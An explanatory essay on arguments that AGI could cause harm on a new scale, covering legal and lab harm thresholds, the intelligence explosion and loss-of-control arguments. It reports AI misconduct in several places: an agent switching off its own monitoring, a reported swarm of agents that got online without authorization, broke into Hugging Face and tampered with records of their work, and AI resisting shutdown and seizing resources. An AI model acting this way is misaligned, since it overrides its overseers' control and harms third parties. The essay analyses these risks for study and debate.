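# The case that AGI could cause harm on a new scale, and how frontier AI labs present it

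## What would count as harm on a new scale?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Since the 2010s, several companies have set out to build it. Most of them, and many academic researchers, say it could do more damage than any earlier technology, and the worst outcome they describe is human extinction. Other researchers find that outcome far-fetched, and some critics think the warnings benefit the companies that issue them. The dispute is hard for newcomers to follow, partly because the people in it use the same words ("catastrophic", "severe", "scale") for harms of very different sizes.

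### The vocabulary

The labs do not agree on what AGI is. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Researchers at Google DeepMind instead proposed levels in *Levels of AGI* (2023), based on how well a system performs and across how wide a range of tasks. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, prefers the term "powerful AI". OpenAI's 2025 page *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so AGI need not arrive on a particular day. Superintelligence is a later stage, in which AI is far more capable than the best people in nearly every field.

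Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable models. California law uses a similar term, "large frontier developer", for a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations.

Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, as when a poisoner gets help from a chatbot. OpenAI defines misuse somewhat more broadly than most, to include censorship and surveillance. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers did not intend. An example is a programming agent that switches off its own monitoring to finish a job, even though nobody involved wished any harm.

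Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment does not always lead to it, since developers who notice a misbehaving model can often retrain it or shut it down. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document on legal compliance, describes the danger as an inability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". That wording does not specify how long the inability lasts or how much of the world it affects, so it covers both a single program that runs for an afternoon after its operators try to stop it and a permanent takeover.

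### Four meanings of "scale"

OpenAI's phrase "harm at a new scale" comes at the end of the paragraph on human misuse in its 2025 safety page, after phishing and scams, and concerns AI that helps "malicious actors". OpenAI treats AI that undermines human control under a separate heading. The company gives no figure for the scale, so the phrase covers both a fraudster who reaches ten million victims instead of ten thousand and a terrorist group that releases an engineered virus. Further down the page, OpenAI describes possible harms ranging from one affected person to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving".

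A claim that AGI could cause harm on a new scale should specify how many people the harm would reach, how badly it would hurt them, how fast it would arrive and whether they could recover. A harm can be large on one of these measures and small on another. Mass fraud reaches far more people than a plane crash, but most of its victims lose little money, while a plane crash kills nearly everyone it reaches. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, US shares lost roughly a trillion dollars in value within minutes and regained most of it within the hour. Climate change, by contrast, happens over decades, and nobody knows how to reverse much of it.

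In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect (personal, local or global scope) and how severe they are (endurable or terminal intensity). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. He used the name "existential risks" for those that are both global and terminal, meaning they would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

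Bostrom revised the grid in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Severity now ranged from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. His larger change was to extend scope into the future with two new bands, one for harms that last many generations and one, called "pan-generational", for harms that affect all or nearly all future generations. An existential catastrophe is both pan-generational and crushing. A plague that killed half of humanity would be among the worst events in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

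Bostrom justifies the weight he gives to recovery with a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit asked readers to consider peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because only the second also prevents every later generation from existing. Someone who gives little weight to people not yet born can reject this view and hold that killing the final one percent adds only about one percent to the harm. Whether extinction is a separate category of harm is therefore an ethical question that no finding about AI will settle.

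Bostrom's category also includes outcomes in which nobody dies, such as permanent stagnation, or a badly flawed future such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends. Death tolls cannot measure these outcomes. Calling one of them existential requires a view about what humanity's potential is and what would count as wasting it, and people will differ on that far more than on whether a plague is bad.

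The grid has no axis for speed, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on dangerous capabilities, takes speed into account. OpenAI monitors a capability most closely only if the resulting harm meets five conditions, one of which is that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". A slow harm can therefore qualify, but only if it has no feasible remedy. A gradual rise in inequality would probably fail this test, although OpenAI lists inequality as a concern elsewhere.

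Another of the five conditions is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not have caused it at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. On this reading, an old harm becomes new when different people become able to cause it. For example, governments have been able to make biological weapons for most of a century. If a lone graduate with a laptop could make one, the weapon would be no deadlier, but far more people could use it.

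### The numbers in law and company policy

The lowest figures come from legislators. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) it was the first US law on the safety of frontier AI. It has been in force since January 1, 2026. The text, in the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has "catastrophic risk" begin at the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or at more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things:

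- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This threshold is very low compared with the harms discussed in the extinction debate. Fifty-one serious injuries would meet it, even with no deaths. The crash of one mid-sized airliner can kill more people than that, and the White House estimated that NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage. The threshold also applies only to single incidents, so a thousand separate AI-run thefts of $2 million each might never count, even though they would cost $2 billion in total.

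The low threshold makes more sense given what SB 53 requires. Large developers must publish a safety framework, summarize their risk assessments and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, but they do not have to stop anything. A legislature that wants early notice of trouble has good reason to set the threshold far below the disaster it fears. The number is a threshold for reporting, not California's estimate of how bad things could get.

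New York originally set a higher threshold than California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two states, gives New York's threshold as 100 deaths or $1 billion and California's as 50. That comparison is now out of date, because the amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's 50 people and $1 billion almost word for word. It also says that a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, the final version narrows the third item on California's list by requiring that a model evade control in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This clause is itself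 part of the definition of catastrophic risk, so the definition is partly circular, and a court may one day have to resolve the problem.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold, defining "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That is at least forty times California's threshold in lives and two hundred times in money. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size. The consequences are also heavier, since OpenAI commits to halting further development at the level it labels "Critical" until it has specified adequate safeguards. For biology, it describes the danger at that level as millions of deaths.

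OpenAI also uses "severe harm" for something far smaller. On May 28, it published its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to show how it meets the California law and its European counterpart. In that document, the risks of "severe harm" include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. OpenAI acknowledges that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, but readers still have to check which document they are reading when they see "severe harm." OpenAI has also changed its terms over time. In the first version of the Preparedness Framework, it wrote of "catastrophic" risks where it now writes of severe harm (OpenAI, 2023). The terms may change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way, though in *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, OpenAI was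 still judging its newest model by the existing thresholds.

Anthropic gives no number. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, gives "catastrophic risk" its "plain meaning": the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilization of global systems. Anthropic deals with SB 53's thresholds in separate documents. The policy comes closest to a figure in a footnote on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, where the company has in mind events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. One threshold in the policy concerns the global balance of power rather than deaths. Anthropic sets it at AI that could automate the work of top research teams, because fast progress in fields such as weapons or AI itself could upset that balance. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also gives no death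 toll. It defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could, without safeguards, pose a heightened risk of "severe harm", and leaves the size of that harm to judgment.

Past disasters help show how large these thresholds are. The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed about 3,800 people by the state government's count, and later estimates run to 15,000 or more. Countries have reported about 7 million COVID-19 deaths to the World Health Organization, which estimated the true toll for 2020 and 2021 alone at nearly 15 million. Estimates for nuclear war come only from models. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, most of them through famine after soot darkened the sky. Other scientists dispute how much soot the fires would produce, so that figure is near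 the upper end of the plausible range.

| Threshold or event | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| State of California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage |
| New York State Legislature, RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or losses |
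| *Bhopal gas leak, 1984* | About 3,800 deaths by official count; later estimates of 15,000 or more | |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| *COVID-19* | About 7 million reported deaths; nearly 15 million estimated for 2020 and 2021 | Trillions of dollars |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No number; existential threats or global destabilization, with COVID-19 as a yardstick for new weapons | No number |
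| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | No number; "severe harm" | No number |
| *US–Russian nuclear war (model estimate)* | More than 5 billion deaths | |
| *Human extinction* | About 8 billion deaths, and no later generations | |

The word "catastrophic" covers harms ranging from California's threshold to human extinction. The COVID-19 estimate is about 300,000 times that threshold, and extinction would be about 160 million times it, not counting future people.

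The definition matters in practice because SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that assures California that its model poses no such risk is ruling out 51 serious injuries in one incident. If the company used "catastrophic" in Anthropic's sense, the same assurance might leave open almost any harm short of worldwide collapse. Critics face the same difficulty, because a good argument that AI will not end humanity doesn't show that it couldn't help someone kill a few thousand people.

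## Why would general, autonomous AI make the worst outcomes larger?

Anyone who wants to do enormous harm today needs skilled people, time and accomplices, and usually runs short of at least one. The argument that AGI could cause harm on a new scale is that it could supply all three cheaply, whether it obeyed a malicious user or worked against people in general because of a training failure. Most of that argument rests on six properties of AGI. The further claim that AI will soon improve itself at an explosive rate would, if true, strengthen the argument, but not all six properties depend on it.

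### Six properties that could multiply harm

Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so a developer that can train one has enough chips to run many copies at once. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, puts the number at probably hundreds of thousands and forecasts many millions within a few years. A developer with a hundred times more computing power for training would build a model that needs only about ten times as much to run, so it could run ten times as many copies. A human virologist, by contrast, takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, and can't be copied. But if early AI systems need thousands of seconds to match one second of expert thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

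Speed matters because most defenses begin with a person noticing something. If a bank's fraud team needs a day to spot a new scheme, an attacker working at ten times human speed gets ten days' work done before the team notices. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei expects powerful AI to take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where it has to wait for the physical world or for slower software.

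Narrow programs can do great damage, but only of one kind. The automated trading programs that contributed to the flash crash of 2010 could do nothing but trade. A general system could write malware, draft the email that delivers it and work out how to hide the proceeds, so a plan would not stall because one specialist was missing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI becomes very dangerous once it surpasses enough human abilities, even if it lags on the rest. Gaps in its abilities still help defenders, since a plan can fail if the AI lacks even one of the skills it requires.

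Autonomy makes the number of copies matter. A chatbot acts only when someone prompts it, so keeping fifty million of them busy would take something like fifty million users. Agents can keep working once they have a goal. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours. Each model succeeded only half the time at these lengths, so long unsupervised jobs still often failed.

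Copies of one model also share its flaws. Suppose ten human inspectors each have a 1 percent chance of missing a fault, for unrelated reasons. The chance that all ten miss it is one in a hundred billion billion. If ten copies of a model each have the same 1 percent chance, but always miss the fault for the same reason, the chance that all ten miss it is still 1 percent.

The best-known real case dates from the summer of 2026. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their own work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal. Because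 the agents exchanged messages, the incident is weaker evidence about what identical copies do when they have no contact. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same fault could take over the internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That sum alone would meet OpenAI's threshold for "severe harm", but Amodei gives no calculation to support it. Developers can, however, repair a shared flaw in every copy at once.

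The last property is independence from human helpers. Large crimes and coups have always needed many people, some of whom may refuse, leak or desert. The hard-liners' coup attempt in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament. Chan and colleagues warn that automating key state functions could reduce the human support needed to seize power, and Pachocki foresees a few people with a large computer doing what once took thousands of experts. AI systems could also refuse, but only if their developers trained them to and nobody undid the training.

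### The country of geniuses

Amodei combines these properties in a thought experiment about a country of 50 million people that appears around 2027. Each person is far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and the country takes ten cognitive actions for every one the rest of the world takes. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what a national security adviser should worry about. Multiplying his two figures gives the thinking capacity of 500 million experts. By comparison, UNESCO counted nearly 9 million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018.

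The multiplication overstates the country's power, because few projects consist only of thinking. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for machines with many processors, corrects for this. If a fraction *p* of a job runs *s* times faster and the rest runs at its old pace, the whole job runs 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Suppose a 100-day project has 80 days of thinking and 20 of building, shipping and waiting for results. If the thinking goes ten times faster, it takes 8 days and the whole project takes 28, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would still take 20 days, so faster thinking can never speed it up more than five times.

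| Share of the project that is thinking | Speed-up if thinking runs 10 times faster | Most that any speed of thought could give |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Extra copies of the AI can cut some of the remaining 20 days. A thousand copies could direct a thousand experiments at once, given enough laboratories, but they could not speed up a cell culture that needs a week to grow.

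Uneven speedups may matter more than the average speedup for the size of a disaster. A cyberattack sits near the bottom of the table and a vaccine trial near the top. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. If attack and defense both became 3.6 times faster, the world might be no more dangerous than it is today, but it would be more dangerous if attack became nine times faster and defense only 1.2 times.

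Amodei responds to the objection that the geniuses have no bodies. He says they could take over existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or design robots, and that people already do plenty of work for others they have never met. An AI that hires strangers would still depend on human helpers, but they would be less likely to refuse if they did not know what they were helping with.

### The intelligence explosion

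Amodei's country has a fixed level of ability, but the British statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that such a level would not stay fixed. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", which could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

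Good's argument establishes that each machine could improve on the last, but not by how much. If each improvement were half as large as the one before, progress would continue forever, but the total gain would never exceed twice the first. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers tried to address this with the premise that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supported it by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who designed nothing comparable. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that one case from the earliest days of computing, when discoveries were easy to make, cannot show that the pattern continues. This criticism is fair, and settling the question requires measurement.

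Forethought proposes measuring *r*, the number of times AI software doubles each time the total research effort ever put into it doubles. Software has "doubled" when the same chips can run twice as many copies of the AI, or when the AI's abilities have improved by an equally useful amount. Forethought's model assumes that AI already does all the research and that the stock of chips stays fixed.

A small example shows why the value 1 is the dividing line. Suppose one AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers' worth of ideas double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two systems take three months to write them. If the one after that needs 18, four systems take four and a half months. Progress slows down because research is getting harder faster than the workforce grows. But if the second doubling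 needs only three papers, two systems write them in a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still.

One doubling of software requires 1/*r* doublings of all past research, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last. Twice as many systems share that work, so the time needed is multiplied by 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2. When *r* is 1, that factor is 1 and growth is steadily exponential. When *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, and when *r* is 3, it takes 37 percent less time. If the first doubling took a month, the next ones at *r* = 3 would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. The formula must break down at some point, because it would then imply infinitely many doublings in under three months.

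Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, add the missing limits for Forethought. They start from AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able copies running at 30 times human speed. Their median guess is that this 900-fold increase in labor would speed up software progress only eightfold, because researchers duplicate each other's work and compete for computing power. They also let *r* fall to zero as software nears a ceiling 6 to 16 factors of ten away. In about 60 percent of their simulations, more than three years of AI progress happens in less than one year, and in about 20 percent, more than ten years of progress does. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advise against trusting the exact numbers.

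Davidson and Houlden's estimate of *r* starts from a measurement in computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They double this to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training. Then they lower it in stages to 1.2, mainly because computing power is fixed and ideas grow scarcer. Without the doubling to 2.8, the same steps would end at about 0.6, and progress would fizzle. Their range of 0.4 to 3.6 allows for this. Even at 1.2, their median values make each doubling only about 3 percent shorter than the last once the model accounts for duplicated work and limited computing power, so most of the extra speed comes from the initial jump.

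Chan and colleagues cite a newer, somewhat higher estimate, with central values of 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. If those values held and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year's progress at today's pace would take five weeks. The paper's signatories include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also Pachocki and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

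### What the labs report about their own research

In 2026, labs published figures on how much of this work AI already does. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its main codebase in May, up from a few percent in early 2025. It also says that a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks that estimate is somewhat high too.

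Chan and colleagues report a later, more relevant estimate from Anthropic that the share of its research and development done by AI with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. That is a striking increase, but Amdahl's law applies here too. If AI did that 26 percent instantly and everything else continued at the old pace, research and development as a whole would be only 1.35 times faster. The true gain is probably larger, since AI also speeds up the work that people still lead.

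OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, reports 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in its research organization. OpenAI says it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. People still stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Press accounts can overstate the change. Fortune (2026) reported that several teams had stopped holding office hours to help researchers with technical problems, but OpenAI wrote that attendance had declined at several and that one had stopped.

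Most of these figures measure activity, and all of them come from companies that gain from appearing to be ahead. Results on judgment are more informative, and they show that current AI can often improve on a researcher's poor decision but usually not on a good one. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path and had models suggest what to do next. A second model, which could see how each session ended, rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the human's choice 64 percent of the time. At 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 percent of the time.

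By September, Amodei was writing that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Chan and colleagues, who are more guarded, judge that the gains have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion but are probably approaching it.

### Objections and replies

Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. The first is that people who make a claim this unusual need unusually good evidence. He also notes that rapid growth often stops, and gives the example of a 1960 model that extrapolated past population growth and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

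His second reason is that good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, took so many more researchers that the productivity of each fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Defenders accept the pattern and reply that *r* already accounts for it. The researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, that growth can still explode if returns diminish slowly enough. This answers the claim that diminishing returns rule out an explosion, but it does not show that *r* would stay above 1 for long. Erdil himself, writing with Matthew Barnett in 2025, doubted that a software-only explosion would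 last beyond one factor of ten.

Thorstad's other reasons are bottlenecks, physical limits and the weak link between computing power and performance. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains. His examples of physical limits mostly concern chips, and the Forethought model doesn't require new chips. Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for the model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of tasks that all have to get done, some of which only humans can do. Greater efficiency supplies more AI labor for the other tasks but doesn't let AI do the human-only ones. An explosion therefore also requires AI to become more capable, so that the share of human-only tasks keeps shrinking. Anthropic already has a small version of this problem because its staff now struggle to review code as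 fast as Claude writes it.

Computing power for experiments is the bottleneck with the most direct evidence, and the evidence conflicts. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily labs can replace computing power with researchers' thinking. In their baseline model the two are good substitutes, so more thinking could sustain progress without more chips. When they assumed instead that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, more of one was useless without more of the other. Davidson and Houlden assume a case in between. Nobody outside the labs has the data to settle this, and OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other limits ease.

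Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, add data and computing power for training to the list of inputs that could run short. Training runs alone can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues suggest ways around some of these limits, such as upgrading an existing model repeatedly instead of training a new one. In mathematics and coding, AI can also learn from its own attempts, because a computer can check the answers at once. Feedback in biology is slower and noisier, so an intelligence explosion might make AI superb at programming well before it became superb at virology.

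Progress outside the lab can still be slow. Anthropic accepts that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward, and researchers who regard AI as a normal technology expect such delays to determine how quickly most of its effects arrive.

### If there is no explosion

Even if the skeptics are right that *r* will stay below 1 or that a shortage of chips will hold the loop back, AI would still be fast and easy to copy, and its copies would still share flaws. These are features of software running on chips that already exist. Autonomy has grown from minutes to many hours without an intelligence explosion. To replace human helpers, systems need only be competent at particular jobs, such as writing code or watching camera feeds, which doesn't require superintelligence. Generality is less certain, because it depends on ordinary progress continuing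 in fields where AI is still weak.

Progress could still be fast in a fizzle. In Forethought's example with *r* at 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in the first year after full automation, which Forethought compares very roughly with the current pace of progress. But the world would have more warning, because capabilities would arrive over years. Rivals would have a better chance of keeping up with the leading developer, and governments could respond to small disasters before larger ones became possible.

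The absence of an intelligence explosion would weaken the extinction scenarios most, because many of them assume AI far more capable than any human institution, which might then take decades to develop or never arrive. A catastrophe that killed thousands or even millions of people could happen with less capable AI, if it supplied the skill or labor that someone had lacked.

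## How could developers lose control, and why might the loss be permanent?

An owner can usually turn off a machine that misbehaves. The argument about loss of control concerns AI systems that would have a reason to prevent this and the skill to succeed. Developers could build such a system unintentionally, because they train AI by rewarding good results and don't directly choose the aims a system ends up with.

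### The argument in six steps

The best-known version comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report that the philosopher wrote as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. He asks how likely it is that all of the following will be true by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands what it could do with more power, and outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, science or persuasion.
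2. There are strong incentives to build it.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion in damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

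Each premise assumes the earlier ones. None requires the AI to be conscious or to hate anyone. It doesn't have to be an AGI either, as long as it is good enough at some of the tasks that matter.

Carlsmith uses the example of an AI that runs an electrical grid to distinguish power-seeking from other kinds of misalignment. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but in certain storms it sends electricity to only one. People in the other town might die, but the fault doesn't threaten humanity, because the system does nothing to stop engineers from fixing it. The system would be far more dangerous if it broke into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or locked the engineers out.

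### Why a harmless goal could lead to a struggle for power

A grid controller might lock the engineers out because that would help it deliver electricity to the favored town. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that a few intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro illustrated the idea with a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. He argued that unless its designers took special care, the robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. These actions would help it win, since it can't play while switched off and would win more games with more computing power.

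Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His list of convergent goals includes survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He paired this idea with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If that is right, nobody can count on a very intelligent system to work out that it should be kind.

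Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that an option that keeps more outcomes within reach is better under most rankings of those outcomes. In a simplified case, a system can either shut down or stay on and reach any one of nine other outcomes. If it ranks all ten at random, shutting down comes first only one time in ten, so 90 percent of possible rankings favor staying on.

Simple systems already show something similar. When OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a virtual world, it rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight, but they also learned to seize movable boxes and ramps and lock them in place. Carlsmith, who gives this example, adds that the experiment seems to have been designed to test whether the players would learn to use tools.

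An AI might also learn in training to seek power out of habit, without reasoning its way to it each time. Amodei describes this route, although he doubts it is inevitable. Developers train models on many kinds of tasks, from writing apps to designing drugs. If gaining power helps with most of those tasks, a model could learn to seek power in general and keep doing so outside training.

### Carlsmith's calculation

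Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and multiplied them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

That is a 5 percent chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He warned that the figures were subjective and unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Even if he had been certain of the first two premises, the original product would have been only 9.9 percent, so he must also have become more worried about a later premise or about scenarios that the six premises don't cover.

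The total is the product of the premises' probabilities, so changing any one of them changes the total in proportion. If premise 3 went from 40 to 80 percent, the total would double to about 10 percent. The table uses alternative probabilities from "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, whom the forecasting company Good Judgment asked about the premises in 2023. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The last column shows what his 5 percent would become if he adopted only the superforecasters' figure for that row.

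| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | His total with their figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such AI is possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 6.3% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 5.8% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 7.4% |
| 4. Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% | 2.0% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% | 0.6% |
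| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.2% |

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people would build such systems and find them hard to align, but they were far more optimistic about what would happen next. They disagreed with him most about premise 5, which concerns whether people could contain a system that had already gone wrong. Replacing his figure for that premise with theirs would by itself cut his overall estimate to an eighth.

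Their six figures multiply to only 0.2 percent, but when asked directly for the overall probability, they said 1 percent. Such a gap is one reason to distrust long chains of premises. People may be reluctant to give any single step a very high probability, and they may forget that each step assumes the earlier ones have happened. Someone who thinks every step is likely, and gives each of the six 80 percent, ends up at 26 percent overall.

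Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, made this kind of complaint when he reviewed the report. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agreed that the risk is at least 5 percent but called that figure "much too low". He prefers to list the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If there are six, each with an 80 percent chance, the probability of disaster is 74 percent. This approach uses the same arithmetic but puts the burden of proof on the optimists. Soares put the overall risk above 77 percent, while Thorstad, who also reviewed the report, put it at 0.00002 percent. Because expert estimates differ so widely, the calculation is more useful for finding where people disagree than for measuring the danger.

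### Disaster by default, or a serious possibility?

Soares later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will kill everyone. They see disaster as the default outcome and think avoiding it would take an extraordinary effort.

They start from the fact that developers grow AI systems rather than design them line by line. Training selects for behavior that earns rewards, and the aims behind that behavior could be almost anything. They point out that evolution selected humans for having offspring and gave them a taste for energy-rich food, yet humans invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. They argue that a superintelligence would likewise end up with aims its makers had not foreseen, and that very few possible aims are best served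 by leaving eight billion people alive and in charge of the planet's resources. It wouldn't need to be hostile to remove people who were obstacles to its aims.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that engineers would get only one real attempt. Engineers can safely test safeguards only on systems too weak to take over, but the safeguards have to work on the first system strong enough to do so. They compare this with a space probe, which nobody can reach for repairs after launch.

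The analogy with evolution is weaker than it looks, because developers can examine a model throughout training and change what they reward, whereas evolution involved no foresight or inspection along the way. Carlsmith makes a similar point about the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, since chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. Better control over training makes the outcome depend less on chance, though it doesn't guarantee good aims. The claim that developers would get only one attempt is stronger, but it depends on a fairly sharp jump from systems that could not take over to one that could. A fast intelligence explosion would make such a jump more likely.

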